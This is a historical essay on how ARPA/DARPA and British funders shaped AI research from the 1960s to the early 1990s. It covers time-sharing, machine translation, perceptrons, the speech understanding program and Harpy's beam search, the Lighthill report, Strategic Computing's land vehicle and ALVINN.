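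ARPA had its own aims. "I wanted interactive computing, I wanted time-sharing", Licklider recalled, and he justified Project MAC to the military as research on command and control. According to Gilliam, the office asked its main laboratories for specific work, some of it fairly applied, and the departments could spend the rest of their grants on their own interests. But the office's AI topics included problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and robots, which covered nearly everything an AI researcher might want to do. McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could therefore regard their research as essentially free of immediate applications. ARPA's funding of computing in the 1960s was partly problem-driven and partly curiosity-driven, but its funding of AI was mostly curiosity-driven.

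Historians disagree about how far military purposes shaped the work. Paul Edwards argued that concerns about command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision. The columnist in Communications of the ACM regards the field's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who used a little of the Cold War money to pursue their own obsessions. Both could be right, since Edwards was writing about Licklider, who gave out the money, and the columnist about the founders who received it.

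### What the laboratories produced

Time-sharing was the clearest case of ARPA getting what it wanted. A time-shared computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. Sharing a large computer was cheaper than buying several small ones, because a computer that cost twice as much was about four times as powerful. But MIT's first time-sharing system ran in 1961, before Licklider's ARPA office existed, and its designers had an NSF grant, according to the National Research Council. Project MAC began with that system and then built a much larger one, Multics, with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. By 1967, 20 firms were competing to sell time-shared computing.

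Many of the other results came from the researchers' own interests. Richard Greenblatt of Project MAC wrote a chess program that beat a ranked player in a tournament, according to Defense Media Network. Robotics had a more practical aim. In 1966 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which was separate from the university's AI laboratory, opened a center to develop machines that could gather and pass on information in hostile surroundings. Building its mobile robot, Shakey, required basic research in vision, language and planning.

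| Result | What it did | Had a funder asked for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | Let many people use one computer at once | Yes, although NSF had paid for MIT's first system |
| LISP | Made it easier to write programs that handle symbols | No. McCarthy began it before ARPA funded AI |
| Mac Hack VI | Played tournament chess | Apparently not |
| STRIPS, a planning program for Shakey | Worked out a series of actions that would reach a goal | Only indirectly. The aim was a useful robot |
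| DENDRAL | Worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements | Partly. NASA, which gave an early grant, had planetary landers in mind |
| Unix | Ran a computer more simply than Multics did | No. Bell Laboratories researchers wrote it after Multics frustrated them |

DENDRAL began at Stanford in 1965 and took almost ten years to develop. Feigenbaum and his colleagues, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, wanted to know whether a machine could reason like a scientist. They gave the program rules about chemistry, and it came to rival expert chemists on some kinds of molecule. Its lasting contribution was the method of writing down an expert's knowledge as rules, which led to the expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s. NASA helped pay for the work because it had a practical interest in it, but did not need that method for a spacecraft.

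LISP had even wider influence. It needed automatic memory management to run well, and the designers of many later languages, including Java, adopted the idea.

Several of the period's most important ideas came before ARPA's large grants. Researchers had developed heuristic search, list processing, LISP and the perceptron by 1960, with modest support from other funders. ARPA's money made more difference to work that needed expensive computers and large teams, such as time-sharing and robotics, and it allowed the laboratories to train many more students. Without ARPA, companies might not have paid for this work. IBM had supported AI early on, but around 1960 an internal report strongly opposed broad support for it.

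### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The clearest example of problem-driven funding in this period was computer translation of Russian. Military and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet scientific and technical writing, and they hoped machines could translate it faster and more cheaply than people. Unlike most AI research, this work had an obvious standard of success, because human translators were already doing the job at a known price.

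The Department of Defense, NSF and the CIA sponsored the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to investigate progress in machine translation. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was no shortage of translators. It saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future. ALPAC recommended that the government support research in linguistics and tools to help human translators. American funding for machine translation then dried up, according to Communications of the ACM.

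Machine translation was a reasonable problem to set, but computers of the time were far too weak for it, and researchers did not understand language well enough. Open-ended grants would not have removed either obstacle, but they might have kept more people working on translation until better methods came along, since the committee's comparison with human translators, though a fair test of a translation service, was poorly suited to showing whether researchers were learning about language.

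Machine translation's definite goal also made its funding easier to cut. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any job in an organization in "much less than 25 years". He was as overconfident as anyone in machine translation, but no committee could have shown in 1966 that he was wrong. ARPA's AI laboratories kept their funding through the rest of the decade without having to show that machines could do a job as cheaply as people.

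### The small circle and the perceptron

Critics of ARPA's early funding can point out that it went to a small group of people who knew one another. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA. He gave MIT a great deal of money, later returned there to run Project MAC, and then went back to ARPA to head the same office again. Computer science departments outside the favored few complained that ARPA had unfairly overlooked them. Unlike NSF, ARPA did not have to consider how it spread its money around the country. The National Research Council adds that ARPA did little to help the students it had trained continue the same research at other universities, though they took its ideas and tools with them.

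The most serious form of this complaint concerns neural networks, the family of learning machines that includes the perceptron. The leaders of ARPA's main AI laboratories favored symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by rules. In 1969 two of them, Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of machines like Rosenblatt's, which had great difficulty, for example, telling whether a figure was all in one piece. Their proofs applied to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that more layers would not help, but many people took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless.

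Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that neural network research had begun to decline before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had left neural networks for other engineering problems, such as antennas and telephone systems, by the mid-1960s. The group at SRI ran out of money for its learning machine in 1966 and went on to build Shakey. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, was certain that Rosenblatt had been unable to get more money well before the book appeared. According to a popular account, the book cut off the field's funding. Minsky and Papert did say that they had written it partly because they thought neural networks were wasting money and effort.

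Denicoff recalled ONR making grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. He thought Rosenblatt never attracted that kind of money because he was not offering a large practical benefit. If so, ARPA applied a double standard, since it asked Minsky's group for very few practical results. But the evidence about Rosenblatt's funding is inconsistent. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until he lost most of it to the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 restriction on military support for research.

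Olazaran argues that symbolic AI won largely because its supporters had more allies and resources, including ARPA's backing and control of the best computers. In a journal article, Olazaran also attributes the "official" history, in which the book showed that neural networks had to be abandoned, to those supporters' need to establish their field. This is persuasive about how people read the book, but less useful for deciding whether money or technical trouble did more damage to neural network research, because Olazaran assumes from the start that technical superiority results from winning a scientific dispute and cannot cause the win.

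Nobody yet had a good way to train several layers of weights, and finding one was the key to the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. The weights in Rosenblatt's machine were electrical parts turned by motors, and the machine filled a room. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, believed that a larger one would have been pointless at the time. A few modest grants for work on the training problem would have been a better investment than a giant perceptron, and NSF specialized in small grants to individual researchers. But Denicoff remembered that Rosenblatt had failed to get the money he needed from NSF as well.

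## Military relevance and the speech understanding program, 1969 to 1980

In the 1970s Congress and later, more effectively, ARPA's own director pressed the agency's AI laboratories to show that their work was useful to the military. Meanwhile, ARPA ran a five-year program to build machines that could understand speech. The program set targets for vocabulary size and error rate, which made it the first clear test in AI of a problem defined by numerical goals.

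### The Mansfield Amendment

Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana thought that civilian agencies should pay for more of the country's basic research. His amendment became section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorized military spending for fiscal year 1970. The section prohibited spending that money on any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

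The rule applied only to that year's funding. In October 1970, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced it with a looser one, which required only that research have a "potential relationship" to a military function, as judged by the secretary of defense. The law also called for more government spending on basic research, with a larger share going through NSF. Congress made the looser rule permanent in 1988, according to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020).

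The strict version did limited damage while it lasted. The Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects, according to *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. Only 220 of these were using 1970 money, about 2% of the year's research funds. The Pentagon gave the services no criteria, so officials had to guess what Congress meant. The Navy dropped a 14-year-old project on preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not stay in the service long enough.

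ARPA did not disqualify any projects. Its director, Eberhardt Rechtin, told Congress that he had already reviewed every project for military value in late 1967 and early 1968. GAO found that ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the military services had and had checked its projects less thoroughly. The auditors questioned a nearly $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioral scientists and thought it might suit NSF better.

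The amendment therefore can't have closed ARPA's AI projects in 1970. But Frank Rosenblatt's division head could have been right to blame the amendment for Rosenblatt's lost grants, since the Navy disqualified almost 9% of its projects.

The demand for military relevance outlasted the law. ARPA had to explain in writing how each project would serve the military, and in January 1970 it began requiring this explanation in every request for a new or extended project. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* attributes ARPA's shift from basic to applied research to the amendment, and says the shift lasted even after Congress softened the wording. But Rechtin's review came before the amendment, and Azoulay and colleagues trace the shift partly to the Vietnam War. The amendment probably strengthened a change that was already happening.

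### Heilmeier and the AI laboratories

George Heilmeier, an engineer who had worked on liquid crystal displays at RCA, became ARPA's director in 1975. He read every order that committed the agency's money, which some of his predecessors had stopped doing, and put the questions described earlier to anyone who wanted funding. He had little patience with the AI laboratories. Heilmeier (2007) recalled in *DARPA Director George Heilmeier* that they expected money without proposals and sent him no reports he could use to judge their progress. One visitor told him that his job was "just to get the money to us".

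J. C. R. Licklider, who was back in charge of ARPA's computing office, described the ongoing conflict in a long message to the researchers he funded, *Retransmission of 'Easter Message' Earlier Sent to 'Ernest'* (1975). ARPA had spent over $50 million on basic AI research in more than ten years, and Pentagon officials wanted to know what they had got for it. Licklider's office pointed to time-sharing, programming techniques and expert-level programs such as DENDRAL. But he wrote that the officials really wanted to know "where are the intelligent weapon systems?"

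Heilmeier's list of important things the office could do included having computers read Morse code through noise, pick out key words in speech and help with sonar. He also told Licklider that ARPA would stop funding AI in an "open-ended" way. Most of the research would have to test whether AI could meet real military needs, and other agencies, such as NSF, should pay for more of the basic work.

Heilmeier kept the total AI budget for the following year the same, but it now had to pay for applications too, which left less for everything else. ARPA planned to extend some contracts for only about six months at a time while the laboratories changed direction. That August it told John McCarthy that Stanford had asked for far more money than was available and that one section of its proposal was still not definite enough, according to messages from Russell (1975). Les Earnest, who helped run McCarthy's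 laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries" (quoted in Telepolis).

Licklider disliked the new policy but thought the laboratories were partly to blame. His office's links with the rest of the Pentagon had always been weak, and he worried that basic computer science was "playing so much to itself". He proposed adding engineering groups to put new ideas to use, so that a programming technique might take three years to spread instead of thirty. He was about to return to MIT and feared that Heilmeier would replace him with someone interested only in applications. Heads of the office had usually chosen their own successors, but Heilmeier gave the job to David Russell, an army colonel.

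According to Heilmeier, the two sides compromised, with researchers taking on a few near-term problems and ARPA continuing to fund basic research. One group worked on identifying Morse code senders by the rhythm of their keying, and another on interpreting sonar signals. He called both efforts "reasonably successful". He was speaking more than 30 years later and in his own defense, but Licklider's message supports him on the main facts, including the laboratories' neglect of their military customers. Edward Feigenbaum had already started the sonar project at Stanford, so it was less of an imposition than it sounds. ARPA's computing office was starting to fund it because it suited the new director.

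The Department of Defense, rather than NSF, remained the main federal funder of AI research. The National Research Council found in 1999 that most federal money for AI had come from DARPA and other parts of the department.

### A target for speech

The speech program began in 1971, four years before Heilmeier became director. Speech recognition had a poor reputation at the time. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, argued in 1969 that a machine would not transcribe ordinary speech well unless it knew the language about as well as a native speaker.

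Lawrence Roberts, head of ARPA's computing office, asked a committee under Allen Newell whether a more limited machine was possible. The committee thought so, if the machine dealt with a single subject and used information about that subject to work out unclear words. Paxton (1977) explains in *A Framework For Speech Understanding* that researchers spoke of speech "understanding" rather than recognition because the systems relied on grammar, meaning and context.

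The committee wrote a specification for a system that the teams would demonstrate in 1976. The main requirements, with the results of the system that met them, were:

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speech | Continuous, in a quiet room | Continuous, in a computer terminal room |
| Speakers | Many, all cooperative | Three men and two women |
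| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | About 20 practice sentences |
| Grammar and subject | Artificial grammar, narrow subject | Requests for documents, in a fixed set of sentence patterns |
| Errors in meaning | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing for each second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million instructions |

An error in meaning is one that makes the machine respond wrongly, so a system could mishear "the" as "a" and still pass. The speed target assumed a much faster computer than the researchers had. On the machine at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), Harpy needed more than a minute to process each second of speech.

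ARPA paid about $15 million for the program over five years, but it is harder to say who chose the problem. The committee included Newell and his colleague Raj Reddy from CMU, which built Harpy, and members from the four other organizations that began building complete systems: the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and SRI. The organizations that would do the work therefore helped set the target they would be judged against. Their members were also the people who best knew what was feasible, and the target they set was hard enough that only one system met all of it.

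### How Harpy searched

Harpy grew out of Dragon, an earlier CMU system that James Baker built for his doctoral thesis. Baker treated speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the successive sounds of a word. Each state had a probability of leading to each of the others and a probability of producing any given stretch of sound. Dragon looked for the sequence of states most likely to have produced the whole recording. It was quite accurate but slow, because it updated the score of every state at every moment.

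Bruce Lowerre, another doctoral student, built Harpy, which kept Dragon's single network but needed much less computation to search it. Before anyone spoke, a program built a network of about 15,000 states from the grammar, the pronunciations of all the words and the ways neighboring words run together. Every path through the network from beginning to end was a permitted sentence. When someone spoke, Harpy cut the speech into short segments and compared each one with stored sound patterns.

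Harpy in effect gave every path a penalty for matching the sound badly. Write dⱼ(t) for the mismatch between state j and segment t, and Cⱼ(t) for the lowest total penalty of any path that has reached state j by then. The rule for updating the totals is

Cⱼ(t) = dⱼ(t) + min Cᵢ(t − 1),

where the minimum is over the states i that can lead to j. Harpy then dropped every state whose total was worse than the current best by more than a fixed margin. The name for this method is beam search, because the program follows a narrow band of good possibilities through the network, as if lighting them with a torch.

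Suppose that a grammar permits only four sentences, that the program compares whole words, and that it drops any path more than 3 points worse than the best:

| Permitted sentence | Total after first word | Total after second word | Total after third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the mail | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Send the bill | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Sell the mill | 3 | 4 | **5** |
| Spell the name | 7 (dropped) | | |

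After the first word, "send" is ahead, and a program that kept only the best match would be committed to it. Beam search also keeps "sell", which wins when the last word sounds like "mill". The program never considers "send the mill", even though its total would be only 4, because the grammar doesn't permit that sentence.

The method can discard the right answer, and later evidence cannot restore it. This would have happened after one word if the speaker had mumbled "spell the name". A wider margin makes such mistakes rarer but requires more computing. Dragon's exhaustive search avoided this problem, but Harpy rarely had it in practice and was far faster.

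### Hearsay-II and the other systems

CMU's more ambitious system was Hearsay-II, which Erman and Lesser (1978) described in a tutorial and a retrospective. It had separate modules for different kinds of knowledge, such as syllables, words and grammar. Each module read from and wrote to a shared store of rated guesses, called the blackboard, rather than calling on other modules directly.

For example, a module might find good evidence for the word "Feigenbaum" in the middle of a sentence and post it. A grammar module could then propose words before or after it, and another module could check those against the sound. A scheduler selected the most promising next step. Hearsay-II could therefore start wherever the speech was clearest and work outward, whereas Harpy worked from left to right.

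BBN's system, called HWIM for "Hear What I Mean", answered questions about a travel budget, such as the round-trip fare to Chicago. SDC and SRI joined forces after a review midway through the program, but never got their two halves working together, and SDC demonstrated a system of its own. Dennis Klatt, an MIT speech scientist who had served on Newell's committee, compared the final results in a 1977 review:

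| System | Words possible at each point, on average | Test | Sentences understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (CMU) | 33 | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 95% |
| Hearsay-II (CMU) | 33 | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 91% |
| HWIM (BBN) | 195 | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 44% |
| SDC's system | 105 | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 24% |

The second column makes the last one hard to interpret. A grammar that allows 195 words at each point permits about 7,000 times as many five-word sentences as one that allows 33, so BBN had set itself a much harder problem. With a slightly looser grammar, which allowed 46 words, Hearsay-II's score fell to 74%. The teams also used different subjects, speakers and test sentences. Harpy met the specification, but the results don't show that it would have beaten HWIM at HWIM's task.

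### Did the program succeed?

CMU's Harpy system met the terms ARPA had agreed to. It used an artificial grammar, as the specification required. Its error rate was half the maximum allowed, and it needed about a tenth of the computing allowed.

The specification gave no figure for how restrictive the grammar could be. That was a serious omission, because a team could greatly reduce its error rate by allowing fewer sentences. Harpy could not understand a sensible request that was missing from its network, so users would have had to learn which sentences it allowed. Changing the grammar meant rebuilding the network, which took about 13 hours of computer time.

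The researchers hoped for a second five-year program, but DARPA turned them down. The teams gave their final demonstrations in September 1976, although popular accounts often say that DARPA canceled the speech work in 1974 out of disappointment. Heilmeier had expressed doubts well before the demonstrations, so the results cannot explain them. Licklider reported in April 1975 that Heilmeier had been "very cool" toward the program and had only just come to accept it, on condition that the military had a clear use for such systems. The program was also criticized because none of the services had a project ready to take it over. In *An Interview with Allen Newell*, Newell (1991) discussed Heilmeier's attempts to cut AI research, and speech recognition in particular.

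DARPA was entitled to decide that it had no use for a slow machine for finding documents, but ending the program was a poor decision if the purpose was to advance speech recognition. The program had just shown which approach worked best, and the obvious next step was to give every team the same test with a less restrictive grammar. DARPA did not return to speech research on a large scale until the mid-1980s, when it made shared tests the center of the work.

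### What lasted

Beam search long outlasted Harpy's network of document requests, which was soon obsolete. Speech recognizers kept using beam search for decades, as did programs for machine translation and text generation, which also have to choose a sequence of words from an enormous number of possibilities. It is a fundamental discovery in the sense used here. The specification did not prescribe a search method, but it required a large vocabulary and a fast response. Dragon was too slow to meet these requirements, so the target gave Lowerre a good reason to look for a shortcut.

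Dragon's probabilistic approach was even more important, but ARPA's target contributed less to it. Leonard Baum and other mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the government's codebreakers, had worked out much of the theory in the 1960s. Baker learned of it there and saw that it could apply to speech. A group at IBM was developing similar methods independently of ARPA's target. The approach, based on hidden Markov models, dominated speech recognition from the 1980s until neural networks replaced it.

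The blackboard design also lasted, mostly outside speech. Feigenbaum's sonar program used one to combine signals from underwater sensors with intelligence reports and knowledge of how ships behave. Heilmeier therefore got one of the applications he wanted partly from the speech understanding program, which he had doubted. Newell became interested in Harpy as a possible model of how people perceive speech, although no one at ARPA had asked about that.

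The program's planners expected progress to come from machines that reasoned about grammar and meaning. Hearsay-II fitted that expectation much better than Harpy, which worked everything out in advance and then looked for the best path. If ARPA had specified the method as well as the target, it would probably have paid only for something like Hearsay-II. But CMU was free to develop rival designs under the same contract, and Harpy, a student's side project, outperformed Hearsay-II.

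### The Lighthill report in Britain

British AI researchers had no such specification. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of their work, gave grants for projects they proposed themselves. In 1972 it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's opinion of the field. It published his report the next year with several replies.

Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, which covered practical tasks such as recognizing printed characters, and of using computers to study the brain and behavior. The third part, which he called the bridge, mainly involved building robots and general problem-solving programs, and was supposed to help the other two. He thought it had largely failed to do so. He wrote that no part of AI had made discoveries with "the major impact that was then promised" when researchers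 entered the field.

His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten choices at each step has a hundred possibilities to consider after two steps and ten billion after ten. Methods that worked on toy problems broke down on realistic ones unless people gave the program a great deal of knowledge about the subject. Harpy's success three years later fits this argument fairly well, since it depended on a narrow subject and a handwritten grammar. But its beam search also showed that a general method could make an enormous search manageable.

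The replies disagreed about what AI was for:

- Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that Lighthill's "bridge" was basic research with its own aim, a general theory of intelligence, and that the council should judge it as such.
- Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought that AI's main value lay in explaining the human mind. In his reply he proposed the name "cognitive science" for the wider subject.
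- Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's work on robots, defended machine intelligence as a field and wanted Britain to invest more in it.
- Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely sided with Lighthill.

McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on British television in 1973, made much the same point as Sutherland in a published review. He thought Lighthill had left out the study of intelligent problem solving for its own sake, and pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. But he admitted that much AI work suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers got a computer to do something new and announced it without explaining what anyone had learned about intelligence.

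Sutherland and McCarthy were right that Lighthill had judged basic research mainly by its usefulness to other fields, but they could not offer the council a better test. Harpy's critics could at least say exactly what was wrong with its target, but the two sides in Britain could not agree on what would have counted as success. The nearest thing to a standard was the researchers' own predictions, which had been far too optimistic.

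The council became much more reluctant to pay for AI, and Michie's robotics group lost its support, although smaller efforts continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The group had just built Freddy, a robot that could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and put them together. Other Edinburgh work from those years turned out to matter more. Robert Kowalski helped to develop logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Robert Boyer and J Moore wrote the first version of a theorem prover that engineers later used to check computer chip designs. Both projects were only beginning in 1972, so Lighthill could hardly have foreseen either result.

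## Strategic Computing and its foreign rivals, 1982 to 1993

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, and officials in Washington and London feared that the rest of computing would follow. The American and British governments responded with large programs. The three countries chose much the same problem at about the same time, but they differed in how much of the solution they specified in advance.

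### Japan's Fifth Generation and Britain's Alvey Programme

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Japanese computer manufacturers lent staff to a new central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT).

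The planners started from the view that intelligent machines would work by logical inference. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* gives the central function of future computers as "logical inference using knowledgebases" and names logic programming as the language for it. Robert Kowalski had helped to develop logic programming at Edinburgh. Given that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carl's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent. A machine with many processors could follow many such chains of reasoning at once, so ICOT designed parallel computers, a programming language and an operating system for this kind of work.

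The project ran in stages of three, four and three years. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT planned each stage in detail at the end of the previous one, and the budget depended on what the engineers had achieved. This allowed ICOT to change how it pursued a logic machine, but a review every few years was unlikely to lead anyone to reconsider whether to build one.

The project largely succeeded as engineering, and ICOT built working parallel machines. The German researcher Wolfgang Bibel, in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), praised it for showing that logic could be a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the enormous gains in speed from parallelism. As a specialist in automated reasoning, Bibel was already sympathetic to the approach. In April 1993 the Japanese began a two-year follow-on project to spread the technology, which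 suggests that it was not spreading by itself.

Britain's Alvey Programme began in 1983 and lasted about five years. It was named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it. It cost roughly £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and companies most of the rest. It supported joint projects between companies and universities in chip design, software engineering, human-computer interaction and "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (programs that reason with stored expertise). This brought public money back to British AI ten years after the Lighthill report. The committee chose the fields and clearly favoured knowledge-based AI, but it did not commit the country to one language or one machine.

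### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

DARPA commissioned a history of its Strategic Computing Initiative but stopped paying for the history before it was finished. Roland and Shiman (2002) completed it anyway, as *Strategic Computing*. They drew on more of the agency's records than an outsider could normally see, though they never got everything they asked for. Some of their best documents came from the garages and attics of former employees.

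By DARPA's own accounts, Strategic Computing spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, on top of the agency's usual budget for computing. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office and had helped design the ARPANET, an early computer network, drew up the first proposal. Kahn believed the cuts of the 1970s had left good researchers short of money. He wanted to pay for better chips, parallel computers and AI, and was sure that military uses would follow. He would not predict which uses, and said that asking him to was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find.

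Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, liked the research but did not think he could persuade Congress to fund it in that form. He wanted the plan to promise specific machines by specific dates. In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, to rewrite it. Kahn had drawn the program as a pyramid in which chips supported computers, computers supported AI, and AI made new applications possible. Conway reversed the order, so that the applications determined what the AI had to do, the AI determined what computers it needed, and the computers determined the chips.

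In the plan, DARPA promised an application to each of the main military services. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle, a robot scout that could travel 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h and report its observations. The Air Force would get a pilot's associate, a group of expert systems that would monitor the aircraft, assess threats and talk to the pilot. The Navy would get a battle management system to track the condition of the fleet and help officers draft plans.

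### Why the applications were supposed to pull

The land vehicle illustrates how Cooper expected the pull to work, because it gave everyone from vision researchers to chip designers a number to aim for. The planners estimated that it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Its vision programs would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, while ordinary computers managed 30 million to 40 million. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

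There were good reasons to try this. Vision researchers had tended to work on separate pieces that nobody put together, and a moving vehicle would quickly show whether the pieces worked together. The project would also require universities to work with the companies that built military equipment. Clint Kelly, who managed the vehicle program, also thought researchers were too cautious. He asked them what they could achieve and by when, then raised their figures by about 20%. They objected strongly, and he settled for somewhat less.

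The main flaw was timing. DARPA started the applications and the research together, so the people designing the vehicle could not use the research that their needs were supposed to drive. Contracting made this worse. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, won its contract in August 1984, but DARPA did not sign up most of the vision researchers until 1985, and some not until 1986. DARPA also added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Martin Marietta had to buy most of its components off the shelf.

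Some of the targets were also far out of reach. By the end of the vehicle program, such robots could run about 100 million instructions a second, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). That was at most a hundredth of what the planners had thought necessary.

### The land vehicle's demonstrations

The vehicle was a fiberglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, with a color video camera and, after the first demonstration, a laser scanner that measured distances. Roland and Shiman and the National Research Council give these results:

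| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a fairly straight paved road | 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 km/h |
| 1986 | Follow a road | 4 kilometers at 10 km/h |
| From August 1987 | Cross open country and avoid obstacles | Several kilometers at 3.5 to 5 km/h, completing about 75% of the runs |
| November 1987 | Follow a road with trash cans in the way | An average of 14 km/h and a top speed of 20 km/h |

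DARPA claimed that the first run was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. It had apparently overlooked a Japanese machine that used special hardware to follow white lines at up to 30 km/h in 1977. The cross-country runs were more impressive. The vehicle used a digital map to choose its own way around gullies, bushes and rocks, on a course where a person in a pickup truck could manage only 10 km/h. But the organizers had picked routes without small obstacles, because the vehicle could not reliably detect anything less than two or three feet high.

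Following a road by sight was much harder than anyone at DARPA or Martin had expected. Shadows and dirt on the pavement made the road hard for the vehicle to detect, as did polished pebbles in the surface, which glittered in the low fall sun. Researchers at the University of Maryland wrote one program after another for finding the road. The first sometimes produced a road that folded back underneath itself. The second treated the ground as flat. A third could handle hills but not curves, and a fourth could handle both but was too slow on the vehicle's computers.

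Fixing these failures required slow, careful research on how a machine should interpret a scene, but Martin always had another demonstration to prepare for. It tested the vehicle more than 400 times in the two months before one demonstration. Because the milestones required ever higher speeds, Martin put off work that was best done slowly, such as finding good ways to divide an image into regions. One contractor wrote an obstacle-avoidance program so specialized that it worked on roads but not in a parking lot. The vehicle was also supposed to be a shared test bed for university researchers, but they rarely got to use it.

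On 6 November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration of the Autonomous Land Vehicle, DARPA brought in a panel to review the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told the agency that the project was "too much demo-driven" and that the contractor, Martin Marietta, spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques. DARPA dropped the milestones, then canceled the vehicle the following April. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the huge, slow, white vehicle would be an easy target.

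Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled new technology instead of driving its development. Their conclusion is fair for the first two years but a little harsh for the third, when university software had begun to reach the vehicle and Hughes, another contractor, used the vehicle for the cross-country runs. Those runs depended on connecting the route planner closely to the sensors, so that the vehicle could react quickly to what it met. The National Research Council considers combining planning with quick reactions essential to the performance of later unmanned vehicles.

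### Carnegie Mellon's van and ALVINN

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had worried from the start that Martin would be too busy for experiments. With his support, Carnegie Mellon proposed to build two test vehicles for less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts reduced the order to one, a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab, which carried its computers and the graduate students who programmed them. In early tests it moved at ten centimeters a second. Because the van had no public demonstrations to pass, its researchers could try methods that might fail. Strategic Computing paid for both the Navlab and Martin's vehicle, and both were meant to follow roads, so the main difference between them was the demonstration schedule.

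Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student, used the van to try a neural network called ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. It was tiny even for its time. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network with 1,217 inputs. Of these, 960 gave the brightness of each patch in a coarse camera image, 256 came from a laser range finder, and one indicated whether the road had just been lighter or darker than the ground beside it. The inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 outputs. One output indicated whether the road was now lighter or darker, and the other 45 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in whichever direction had the strongest output.

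For each training image, the correct direction was the one that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. If that was direction 20, the target outputs were 1.00 there, 0.89 at directions 19 and 21, then 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 farther out on each side, and zero everywhere else. A near miss therefore counted as a smaller error than a large one. Pomerleau trained the network by back-propagation, a kind of method Frank Rosenblatt had lacked, which works backward from the errors in the outputs to adjust the weights in every layer.

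Collecting enough photographs of real roads would have been difficult, so Pomerleau wrote a program to draw artificial ones. It had nearly 200 settings, including the width of the road, its curvature and the direction of shadows. ALVINN trained on 1,200 of these images, going through the set 40 times. On new artificial images, it chose a direction within two steps of the right one about 90% of the time. In the real van, it drove 400 meters through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter a second. Carnegie Mellon's conventional program could drive the same path at twice that speed, but it ran on a faster computer and had taken many months to tune, while ALVINN had trained in half an hour.

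The network also learned which features to detect. Its intermediate units learned to detect whole roads when all the training roads had the same width, and edges when the widths varied. Maryland's researchers had been trying to make such choices by hand, with a new program for each kind of road. But ALVINN might waver between the two branches at a fork, and a network trained only on good driving would not learn how to recover from a mistake.

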